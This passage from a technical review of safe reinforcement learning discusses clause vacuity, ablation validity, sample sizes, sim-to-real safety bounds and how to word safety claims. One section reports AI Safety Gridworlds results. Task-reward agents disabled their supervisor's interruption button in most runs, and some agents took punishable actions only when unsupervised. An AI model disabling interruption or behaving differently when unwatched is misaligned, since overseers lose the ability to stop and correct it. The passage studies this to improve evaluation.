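V(π) − average V of the matched policies

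where a matched policy's probability of satisfying the formula is within 0.02 of π's, and its task reward is within 5% of the range of rewards. A positive excess means that the clause mattered less often for π than for equally successful policies.

### Six explanations for a result

Bacchiani used these measures to compare three ways of rewarding an agent during training. The first gives only the ordinary task reward, whether or not the agent satisfies the formula. The second, sparse acceptance, gives one reward at the end of an episode if the episode satisfied the formula. The third, shaping, also rewards progress towards satisfying it. The agents learned by Q-learning, a basic algorithm that keeps a table of estimated values, in worlds small enough for Bacchiani to calculate the best policy exactly.

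Each result falls into one of six categories, which Bacchiani calls regimes:

| Regime | What the comparison shows | Bacchiani's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Matched excess | Among equally successful policies, vacuity depends on the training reward | Prefer policies that exercise the clause, and add tests that trigger it |
| Invariance | The clause plays the same role whatever the training reward | Treat this as a property of the environment, and don't credit the learner |
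| Attenuation | The clause's role varies between runs, but not with the training reward | Report the variation without attributing it to the reward |
| Reward–satisfaction trade-off | The policy with the most task reward is not the one most likely to satisfy the formula | Resolve the conflict between the objectives first |
| Learnability or stability split | A satisfying policy exists, but some training rewards don't find it reliably | Change the training before calling the requirement impossible |
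| Ablation hazard | Weakening the clause and retraining would not be a valid experiment | Design a different experiment |

FrozenLake illustrates matched excess. Over 50 training runs per reward, the excess averaged +0.237 with sparse acceptance, −0.073 with the task reward and −0.165 with shaping. The 95% confidence intervals excluded zero for sparse acceptance and shaping but not for the task reward. Bacchiani repeated the experiment with rewards ten times larger and smaller, different learning settings and another algorithm to check that the result did not depend on one setup.

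The excess is a relative measure, so a negative value doesn't mean that an agent usually exercised the clause. The published averages exactly match a case in which the agent avoided the act square in 44 of the 50 sparse-acceptance runs, 28 of the 49 successful task-reward runs and 24 of the 50 shaping runs. If so, even the best training reward left the reset clause untested in almost half of its runs.

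### Untested clauses and unavoidable ones

Invariance can occur because a rule never takes effect or because agents follow it regardless of their training reward. In Taxi, another standard grid world, the agent picks up a passenger and drops them off. Bacchiani added a rule that a taxi that receives a maintenance warning must later visit a particular location. Every trained taxi avoided the warning, so none had to make the visit. In one version of OfficeWorld, where a robot delivers coffee and mail, the robot must not touch the decorations. Going around them didn't hinder the task, so agents did so whatever their training reward.

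In Water Tank, by contrast, the agents could not avoid triggering the rule. A controller opens and closes a valve to keep the water level within bounds, and after each switch the valve must stay in its new position for a minimum time. A controller that never switched would eventually let the tank overflow or run dry, so it has to switch. Agents trained with sparse acceptance or shaping satisfied the formula almost every time, with a vacuity of 0.

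Neither result is evidence that one training reward is better than another. The Water Tank controllers have shown that they can follow the switching rule, but it is unknown what the taxis would do after a maintenance warning. If the map were changed to make warnings unavoidable, the taxis could start committing violations at once.

The evidence that the environment is responsible in Taxi is weaker than a high environmental floor would be. Bacchiani also applies the invariance label when all the trained policies behave alike, which could happen if three learners all preferred the same route even though another one works. Taxi also had only five runs per training reward. For Water Tank, a floor of 0 shows only that some successful policy exercises the clause. To prove that every successful policy must exercise it, we would need a ceiling, the highest vacuity that a successful policy can have.

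Another version of OfficeWorld shows attenuation. The robot could collect the coffee and the mail in either order, and all 300 policies succeeded with the same reward. About half never used one order, and about half never used the other, but the training reward had no clear effect on which order a policy left unused.

### When agents don't satisfy the requirement

In other worlds, some of the training rewards failed to produce a satisfying policy, so vacuity was not worth measuring. Two of these worlds are grids from Shield-RL, an earlier project on blocking unsafe actions. The agent must visit coloured squares in order while avoiding walls and either bombs or a moving enemy. The table shows how many training runs found a satisfying policy.

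| Grid | Task reward | Sparse acceptance | Shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9, with bombs | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 | 28 of 28 |
| 15 × 9, with a moving enemy | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

Shaping needed at most 3,000 episodes, while some sparse-acceptance runs failed even after two million. The successful runs prove that the requirement was possible to meet, though the failures alone might suggest otherwise. Sparse acceptance gives no reward until the agent has visited every colour in the right order, which an agent exploring at random will hardly ever do.

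Bacchiani also tested three of the AI Safety Gridworlds, small environments that DeepMind researchers published in 2017 to show how agents can go wrong. In Safe Interruptibility, a supervisor sometimes stops the agent before it reaches its goal, and the agent can press a button that disables the interruption. Agents trained with the task reward pressed the button in 47 of 50 runs, while those trained with either of the formula-based rewards pressed it in none. The agents that didn't press it satisfied the formula in only half of their episodes, which is the highest rate possible because an interrupted agent cannot reach the goal.

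In Absent Supervisor, satisfying the formula only 50% of the time is a failure, because the agent must avoid a punishable action even when no supervisor is present. Shaping produced policies that always satisfied the formula, but all the runs with the other two rewards stayed at 50%, which suggests that those agents took the punishable action whenever the supervisor was absent.

In Whisky-and-Gold, drinking whisky on the way to the gold makes the agent's later movements unreliable. The best policy for the task reward avoids the whisky, but only 27 of 50 runs with that reward learned to avoid it reliably. Every run with the other two rewards succeeded. More training fixed the problem, so Bacchiani treats the gap as a difference in stability and speed of learning.

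### Why weakening a requirement can fail as a test

The obvious way to find out whether a requirement influenced training is to weaken it, retrain the agent and compare the policies. Bacchiani proves that this comparison can be meaningless. The proof starts with a strong requirement and a weak one, such that every episode satisfying the strong one also satisfies the weak one:

1. Suppose some policy satisfies the strong requirement with probability 1. It must also satisfy the weak one with probability 1.
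2. Sparse acceptance pays only for satisfaction, so no policy can earn more than this one under either requirement.
3. Shaping adds a payment at each step equal to the change in a measure of progress. Over an episode these changes cancel out, except for the first and last values, and the total reward becomes c + k · P, where P is the probability of satisfying the formula, c is a constant and k is positive.
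4. The policy with the highest P therefore also earns the most under shaping, so the same policy is optimal under both requirements and both rewards.

Deleting the reset clause in FrozenLake leaves both eight-move routes optimal. If the retrained agents take different routes, the reason may be how the algorithm broke the tie. Sparse acceptance and shaping also have the same optimal policies, so the difference between them in FrozenLake must come from which of the tied routes the learner tends to find. This difference matters for testing, even though the reward did not require it.

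Most constrained benchmarks avoid this problem when the cost limit is tight. The agent also maximises a task reward, so removing the limit changes which policy is best, and comparison with an unconstrained baseline is a valid test. If the limit is loose, removing it leaves the best policy unchanged, so any difference in cost may again come from the learner.

An ablation can also fail in simpler ways. Deleting either of two clauses can leave the same weakened formula, so the experiment can't show which clause mattered. Other clauses, such as reaching the goal in FrozenLake, are essential to the formula, so they matter in every success by definition. Bacchiani checked 4,526 clauses from 173 published specifications for these and similar faults, and only 631 passed. No clause in Bacchiani's own test environments passed.

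To show that training influence is measurable at all, Bacchiani trained one group of agents to visit FrozenLake's act square and another to avoid it. Both requirements are achievable with the same task reward, but no policy can satisfy both, so the proof above doesn't apply. The squared maximum mean discrepancy between the groups' movements, which is zero when two distributions are identical, was 0.618. Differences between random seeds alone rarely exceeded 0.026.

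This test is easy to pass, since two groups that each meet their own requirement must behave differently. The result confirms that the measurement can detect an effect when there is one, but does not show whether the original reset clause influenced any agent.

### Estimating vacuity in larger environments

The main limitation of Bacchiani's method is that it gives exact results only for small, finite worlds. The environmental floor requires a calculation over every possible policy, which is feasible on a grid but not for a simulated humanoid. In a continuous environment, researchers would have to estimate the measures from samples, so identifying the regime would become a statistical judgement.

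The vacuity score is the easiest to estimate. A researcher can record test episodes and count how often the situation a rule covers arises. If it never arises in CRAX's 128 evaluation episodes, for example, it probably arises in less than about 2.3% of episodes. The researcher can then start some episodes in that situation, as Bacchiani recommends for policies with high vacuity, and see what the robot does.

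The floor is harder to estimate because a search can only bound it from above. One successful policy with a vacuity of 0.2 proves that the floor is no higher than 0.2. If a search finds only policies with a vacuity of 1, the floor may be 1, or the search may have missed a policy with lower vacuity.

### How many training runs are enough

An interaction is harder to measure than a single effect because it combines the errors of four averages. If the results in each cell of a two-by-two table have a standard deviation of σ over n training runs, the standard errors are

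average effect of the method: σ / √n

interaction: 2σ / √n

Estimating an interaction therefore takes four times as many runs as estimating the average effect with the same precision. In the example with costs of 100, 50, 40 and 20, suppose σ is 20. With five runs per cell, the method's average effect of 35 has a margin of error of about 18, so it is clearly above zero. The interaction of 30 has a margin of about 35, so it could be due to chance. With ten runs per cell, the interaction's margin falls to about 25.

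In *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026), a study of how to pay contributors to open machine-learning challenges, detecting an interaction worth 1% of the baseline score would have taken 132 training runs for each pair of changes. The researchers tested one interaction with ten runs per cell. They had predicted that it would be clearly positive, but the prediction failed.

Ordinary benchmark scores are uncertain too. The confidence intervals for CRAX mentioned earlier come from training every baseline 20 times on each of the eight easiest tasks. The last column of the table uses them to show how low a method's mean cost has to be for the whole interval to stay under the usual limit of 25.

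| Training runs | Half-width of the interval, as a share of the mean | Highest mean cost that is clearly under 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% | 13 |
| 3 | 40% | 18 |
| 5 | 22% | 20 |

The averages combine tasks with very different half-widths. With ten runs, the half-width was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle, but about 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway, because agents occasionally fail to learn anything useful. Small samples can also look more reliable than they are. On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20, because the first three happened to give similar results.

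Many of the Lagrangian methods' average costs in CRAX are between 24 and 26, so close to the limit that more runs won't always settle whether a method passes. Publishing the mean cost with its interval is therefore more informative than publishing only whether the method passed.

Running enough repetitions has become much faster. A PPO training run of 500 million steps on CRAX's Reacher task took 13 minutes on one graphics processor. At that speed, a two-by-two comparison with ten runs per cell would take about nine hours.

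## What a benchmark result says about safety in other environments

Suppose a delivery robot finishes a benchmark with a cost of 24, just under the limit of 25, and a company wants to use it in a warehouse. The company could draw three different conclusions from the result:

- The policy claim: this trained robot will also stay within its cost limit in the warehouse.
- The method claim: the training method will produce a safe robot if the company trains a new one for the warehouse.
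- The ranking claim: the method that did best in the benchmark will also do best in the warehouse.

The claims about the policy, the method and the ranking can each be true when the others are false. If the benchmark's robot exceeds the limit in the warehouse but a retrained one doesn't, the claim about the method is true even though the claim about the policy is false. If the two best methods produce warehouse robots with costs of 40 and 60, their ranking on cost may hold even though neither robot is safe.

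To test the policy claim, the company has to run the finished policy in the warehouse, or in a good copy of it, without further training. To test the method claim, someone has to train new agents in several environments that the method's developers didn't use to design or tune it. Testing the ranking claim requires doing this for every method, with equally careful tuning. For the method and ranking claims, the number of environments matters more than the number of training runs, because a hundred runs on one task can give a precise score but don't show how the method does on other tasks.

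### How a small change in dynamics can overturn a pass

Take a finished policy and two environments with the same starting states and the same cost function. The environments differ only in their dynamics, meaning the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Total variation measures this difference. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two environments give to any event. Suppose the gap is at most e for every state and action, and each step costs between 0 and 1. The largest possible difference in expected cost over H steps then follows:

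1. At the first step, the policy faces the same distribution of states in both environments, so the expected costs are equal.
2. Each transition adds at most e to the gap between the two distributions of states. After t transitions, the gap is at most t·e.
3. Because a step costs between 0 and 1, a gap of t·e changes that step's expected cost by at most t·e.
4. Adding up all the steps gives e · (0 + 1 + … + (H − 1)) = eH(H − 1)/2.

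With e = 0.001 and H = 1,000, the expected cost can change by up to about 500, which is 20 times the usual limit of 25. A policy with a cost of 15 is guaranteed to stay within that limit only if e is at most about 0.00002, or one in 50,000.

This is a worst case, but a simple example comes close to it. Suppose a robot never enters a hazard zone on the benchmark's floor, but on a new floor it has a 0.1% chance at each step of sliding into one and getting stuck there. Its expected cost rises from 0 to about 368. If the robot can instead drive out after ten steps, its expected cost is about 10, and it still passes.

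More generally, if the expected cost of the rest of the episode differs by at most k between any two states, the expected total cost can change by at most e(H − 1)k. A policy's ability to recover therefore matters as much as the size of the change in dynamics.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, give a version of this bound for discounted costs, which they trace to Kearns and Singh (2002). Their version averages the gap over the states that the policy visits in simulation, so errors elsewhere don't count, and it adds a term for different starting states. Without discounting, that term is the gap between the starting distributions multiplied by H, so a gap of 1% can add a cost of 10 over 1,000 steps. With γ = 0.99 and a gap in dynamics of 0.001, their bound is only 9.9, because costs several hundred steps away hardly count. Benchmark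 scores count every step equally, so the larger, undiscounted bound applies to them.

Total variation is a harsh measure for physics simulators. If a slightly heavier robot always ends a step one millimetre short of where the lighter one would, the two next states never coincide, and total variation takes its highest value, 1. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, use the Wasserstein distance instead, which depends on how far apart the next states are. Their bound is

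real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γL / (1 − γ)) · D

where D is the average distance between the simulated and the real next state, and L is the most that expected future cost can change per unit of distance. With γ = 0.99 and an error of one millimetre per step, the added term is about 2 if L is 20 per metre and about 50 if L is 500. L depends on the policy. A robot that drives along the edge of a hazard may have a much higher L than one that keeps its distance, even if both have the same cost in simulation.

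### Trained agents with a different mass and friction

Experiments confirm that a change in physics can raise costs from a few units to hundreds. In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) trained agents, which they call guides, to move Safety-Gymnasium's Point robot around safely without any goal. Each guide earned a bonus for the distance it covered, since otherwise it would probably have learned to do nothing. They then tested each guide on 64 combinations of the robot's mass and friction, using eight values of each, from half to one and a half times the original.

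The robot's actions were disturbed during training to make the guides more robust. One version mixed random noise into each action. In another, an adversary that tried to raise the cost had partial control of the robot. For random noise, the table shows the average cost over the 64 combinations, followed by the worst.

| Share of noise in each action | One hazard (limit 5) | Five hazards (limit 8) | Eight hazards and eight vases (limit 25) |
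|---|---|---|---|
| None | 317; worst 805 | 269; worst 863 | 89; worst 537 |
| 12% | 438; worst 874 | 179; worst 843 | 34; worst 90 |
| 23% | 0.2; worst 2.3 | 22; worst 91 | 127; worst 286 |
| 29% | 0.1; worst 3.2 | 18; worst 96 | 168; worst 859 |
| 35% | 12; worst 135 | 59; worst 272 | 190; worst 834 |

With the original physics, most guides learned to stay safe. With changed physics, the guide trained without noise on the simplest task had an average cost more than 60 times its limit. Two guides trained on that task with 23% and 29% noise met the limit in all 64 combinations. On the other two tasks, no guide met the limit even on average, whatever disturbance it was trained with.

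Zubia and colleagues trained only one batch of guides per setting and warn against using the results to choose a noise level. The results are still strong evidence against the policy claim for guides trained without noise, because the costs are far above the limits.

Low costs under changed physics don't prove that a guide is useful. Zubia and colleagues point out that in many environments, doing nothing is safe whatever the physics. Their cost tables don't include the distance each guide covered, so readers can't use them to tell a careful robot from one that hardly moved.

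The guides were meant to protect another agent, the student, while it learned to reach a goal. The student acted until it incurred a cost, and then the guide took over. In the main test, the robot had 50% more mass and half the friction. With a guide trained on 29% noise, training was almost completely safe from the first epoch, and the student earned more reward early on than one with an ordinary guide. But even a guide's robustness in its own task did not reliably predict how well it would protect a student, because a guide that was safe in that task could still protect a student poorly under the worst dynamics.

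### Methods retrained on other tasks

Tomilin and colleagues use the term "safety transfer" for an experiment that tests none of the three claims. They trained plain PPO on the hardest level of a CRAX task for half the training budget, then trained a safety method on the same task for the other half, starting from PPO's network. In a second experiment, called a curriculum, the agent trained on levels 1, 2 and 3 in turn, with a third of the budget for each.

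On Reacher Reach, every method except FOCOPS exceeded the cost limit when it started from the PPO network, so a policy that has learned to ignore costs can be hard to correct. The curriculum improved most methods on that task. Both approaches helped on Walker Pathway, only the curriculum helped on Humanoid Height, and neither helped on Point Goal.

Neither experiment tested a policy trained at level 1 on a harder level. In the Velocity task, the result can be predicted. The robot, floor and cost limit are the same at levels 1 and 2, but the humanoid's speed limit falls from 1.41 metres per second to 1.06. A humanoid that walks at a steady 1.2 metres per second therefore has a cost of 0 at level 1 but incurs a cost on every step at level 2, for up to 2,000 steps.

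A comparison between two simulators gives some evidence that a training method that works in one environment can work in another. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on the ant's speed-limit task in both CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium, with the same speed limit, ten training runs in each and two million steps per run. In both, the reward approached 3,000 and the cost fluctuated around the limit of 25. The simulators handle contact between objects differently, and the training code also differed, so the method did not depend on one exact setup. But they compared only one task, on which the method already worked, and they did not test policies trained in one simulator in the other.

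The CRAX results can also be used to test the ranking claim, because every method was trained separately on each of the three levels. The table shows how many of the eight tasks each method passed. PPOCost subtracts the cost from the reward with a fixed weight, and PPOSauté lets the agent observe how much of its cost budget is left.

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 7 | 8 | 8 |
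| PPO with a PID multiplier | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| P3O | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| CRPO | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| PPOCost | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| PPOSauté | 3 | 2 | 1 |

On level 1, PPOCost looks as safe as PPO-Lagrangian. On level 3, it passes only two of the eight tasks, while PPO-Lagrangian passes all of them. The likely reason is that PPOCost uses a fixed penalty, which can be large enough for one level but too small for the next, while PPO-Lagrangian adjusts its penalty. This difference would probably matter in other environments too, but the level 1 results alone don't show it.

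Other changes in the ranking mean much less. The PID version failed four tasks on level 2, but its costs on those tasks were between 25.2 and 26.5, so a slightly higher limit would have given it a perfect score.

Tuning can also reverse a ranking on a single task. At first, FOCOPS led PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version and P3O on Point Push at level 1, with a reward of about 50. The tighter restriction on PPO's updates described earlier raised the other three methods' rewards above 80, with costs between 24.9 and 25.9. A company that chose FOCOPS from the first result would have done so because the other methods were poorly tuned.

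### From simulators to robots

Many robotics researchers prepare for differences between simulation and reality with domain randomization. They train the agent in many versions of the simulator, with different values for properties such as friction, and require the average cost to stay within the limit. An agent can meet this requirement and still be dangerous in some versions. If its cost is 10 on nine simulated floors and 110 on a tenth, the average is 20, which is within a limit of 25, but the robot will far exceed that limit if the real floor resembles the tenth.

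SPiDR, the method that As and colleagues developed, adds a penalty for uncertainty to the cost. At each step, several versions of the simulator predict the next state, and the penalty grows as their predictions vary more. The agent therefore learns to avoid situations in which the predictions differ. The researchers prove that a policy that keeps this higher cost within the limit is also safe in reality, provided that the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the simulators' error.

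Checking that condition requires data from the real system, and disagreement between versions of the simulator is only a proxy for error. If every version leaves out the same thing, such as a loose carpet, they may agree and still be wrong. Still, As and colleagues report that policies trained only in simulation satisfied their constraints on two real robots. This is direct evidence for the policy claim on those robots.

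Chane-Sane and colleagues trained four policies for the four-legged Solo-12 robot in simulation, randomizing the dynamics and sensor readings, and gave each policy ten attempts at each of four real obstacles. How often the real robot exceeded its torque limit varied with the obstacle and the training, so a single average would hide these differences. The robot exceeded the limit 0.08% of the time on stairs that it climbed head-on and 1.1% of the time on the high platform. For the version trained to treat the commanded speed as a constraint, the figures were 0.5% and 3.4%.

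Solo-12 also had help that it would not have outdoors. Cameras around the laboratory tracked its position, and a computer used a known map of the course to give it the height of the ground nearby. The result therefore applies to these obstacles when the robot has accurate terrain data. The experiment did not test what the robot would do if it had to sense the terrain itself.

Another approach, like the safety filters discussed earlier, puts the safety rules in a part of the system that moves to the real robot along with the policy. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses a learned policy only to choose where the robot should go next. A planner then finds a path that keeps a set distance from every obstacle. In simulation, the system succeeded in over half of its attempts at the hardest Safety Gym pushing tasks with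 the Point and Car robots, about 20 times the rate of the best earlier method with similar safety.

Yang and colleagues then used the system on a real robot that pushed a box around obstacles, and they describe the deployment as safe. The planner assumes that obstacles stay still and that the robot has accurate information about where they are and which objects it may touch. People walking through a warehouse would break the first assumption, however well the policy did in training. The simulated tests used 50 episodes per policy, so even a policy with no violations could have a true violation rate as high as about 6% at 95% confidence.

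A policy can also keep learning in the real world. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes a remote-controlled race car that started with a policy from a simulator and continued training on the track. Its reward roughly doubled, and it satisfied its safety constraint throughout. This supports the method claim for one car, in a more demanding test than most benchmarks, which evaluate only the finished policy.

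### Testing a new policy before it acts

Tangri and Calliess propose a way to test the policy claim in the target environment without running the new policy there. Their method, Dejavu, requires a policy that is already operating safely in that environment, and works as follows:

1. The old policy runs as usual, and the system records its episodes.
2. A simulator trains a candidate to replace it.
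3. The system reweights the recorded costs according to how much more or less likely the candidate was to choose the recorded actions.
4. From the reweighted costs, it calculates an upper confidence bound on the candidate's expected cost. If the bound is within the limit, the candidate takes over. Otherwise, the old policy continues and the system collects more data or rejects the candidate.

The simulator's errors can't make the test less reliable, because the recorded costs come from the real target. A poor simulator only produces candidate policies that are harder to approve. Tangri and Calliess also divide the permitted risk of error among all future tests. In their experiments, this limited the chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy to 10%.

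The main difficulty is step 3. If the candidate is 20% more likely than the old policy to take each recorded action, the weight is 1.2 after one step and over 80 million after 100. The candidate therefore has to stay close to the old policy. The system also caps the weights, which can only lower the estimated cost, so the guarantee strictly holds only if the cap never takes effect.

Approving a candidate policy also takes much more data when its cost is close to the limit. When most of the uncertainty comes from variation between episodes, halving the gap between the policy's cost and the limit roughly quadruples the number of episodes needed. Many constrained methods finish a benchmark with a cost just under the limit, so their policies would be among the hardest to approve.

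Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on the half-cheetah's speed-limit task, a Point Goal task with 16 hazards, and a version of FrozenLake, with 20 training runs each. The target environment was also a simulation, and they deliberately made the training simulator too optimistic about it. Dejavu met its safety guarantee on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. SPiDR also stayed safe, but Tangri and Calliess had to tune its penalty for each target. An older test of the same kind as Dejavu approved safe policies, but they hardly improved on the initial policy. CPO, which learned directly in the target environment, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the limit.

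The guarantee covers average cost in a target environment whose dynamics never change and whose episodes all start from the same distribution of states. A robot that runs for weeks without a reset and whose tyres slowly wear down meets neither condition.

### Changes that researchers have and haven't tested

The table summarises what changed between training and testing in these experiments, and whether the agent trained again after the change.

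| Experiment | What changed | More training? |
|---|---|---|
| Zubia and colleagues, guides | Mass and friction | No |
| Zubia and colleagues, students | Mass, friction and a new goal | Yes |
| Tomilin and colleagues, curriculum | Hazards or the height limit | Yes |
| Tomilin and colleagues, two simulators | Physics engine and training code | Yes |
| Tangri and Calliess | Simulated dynamics | No |
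| As and colleagues | Simulation to two real robots | No |
| Chane-Sane and colleagues | Simulation to a real robot | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Simulation to a real robot | No |
| *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* | Simulation to a real car | Yes |

Most of these experiments changed the physics. None measured how a trained policy's safety depends on the termination rule, the resets or the cost limit, although these can determine whether an agent passes. Changes in layout have also received little attention, even though thicker pillars alone made one of Hao's robot arms fail in most attempts.

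These tests take little compute in simulation because they require no new training. A researcher can run a trained policy with early termination switched off, with starting positions beside hazards, or with several episodes joined together without a reset, and report the cost for each.

### How to word a safety claim

The wording of a claim should match the tests behind it. The table starts with the weakest claim.

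| Wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "The mean cost was under the limit in this suite, under these rules" | The mean cost with a confidence interval over training runs, plus the limit, episode length, termination rule and starting states |
| "The method brought the cost under the limit in this suite" | The evidence above, plus reward-only and idle agents under the same rules, and factorial tests of any rule that might share the credit |
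| "The method keeps the cost under the limit on tasks like these" | New training runs on several tasks that played no part in the method's design or tuning, with every failure reported |
| "This policy is safe under these named changes" | Tests of the finished policy over the full range of each change and their combinations, with the worst result as well as the average |

If the named change is "in our warehouse", at least some of the evidence has to come from that warehouse. "Safe" in the last row still means that the average cost is within the limit. Someone concerned with individual episodes would also need to know how often an episode exceeds the limit. For an offline method, a certificate on the training data doesn't replace any of these tests.

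The abstract of Zubia and colleagues' paper shows how much the wording can matter. It says that the method produces policies robust to changes in dynamics, "demonstrating safety after transfer to a new environment". The following version stays closer to the results:

In simulation, we varied a robot's mass and friction by up to 50%. On the simplest of three tasks, two of twelve agents trained with random or adversarial disturbances stayed within the cost limit at all 64 settings. None did on the two harder tasks, although on one of them all twelve had lower average costs than an agent trained without disturbances. In one test with a heavier robot and less friction, one of these agents kept a new agent's training almost completely safe from the start.

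The last of these tests did show nearly complete safety after a transfer, so the original sentence isn't false. According to the paper's more carefully worded main text, only some of the agents achieved fully safe transfers. But a reader who saw only the abstract might expect the policies to be safe on all three tasks.

### Whether a benchmark has to promise anything

A benchmark's designers could reply that it is only meant to compare algorithms under equal conditions, not to guarantee safety in deployment. *Safely Transferring to Unsafe Environments with Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Knight and Achiam, 2020) gives this view some support by treating the move from a low-stakes environment to a high-stakes one as a separate research problem. Achiam also co-wrote the Safety Gym paper, so at least one of that suite's designers evidently didn't think that passing it settled whether an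 agent would be safe in other environments.

The reply is valid for papers that only compare methods. For example, Tomilin and colleagues conclude that no method dominates across the CRAX tasks, and their tables fully support this. A paper that also calls its method safe for real-world use needs separate evidence, which several of the robotics papers above provide.

Even a pure comparison usually implies the ranking claim, because most readers want to know which algorithm to try on their own problem. PPOCost's fall from seven passes to two shows how misleading a comparison at a single difficulty level can be. A comparison over many tasks and levels is still a sensible way to draw up a shortlist. The company with the warehouse could use one to choose two or three methods, train them in a simulation of its own building, and test the trained policies there before letting any of them drive near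 people.
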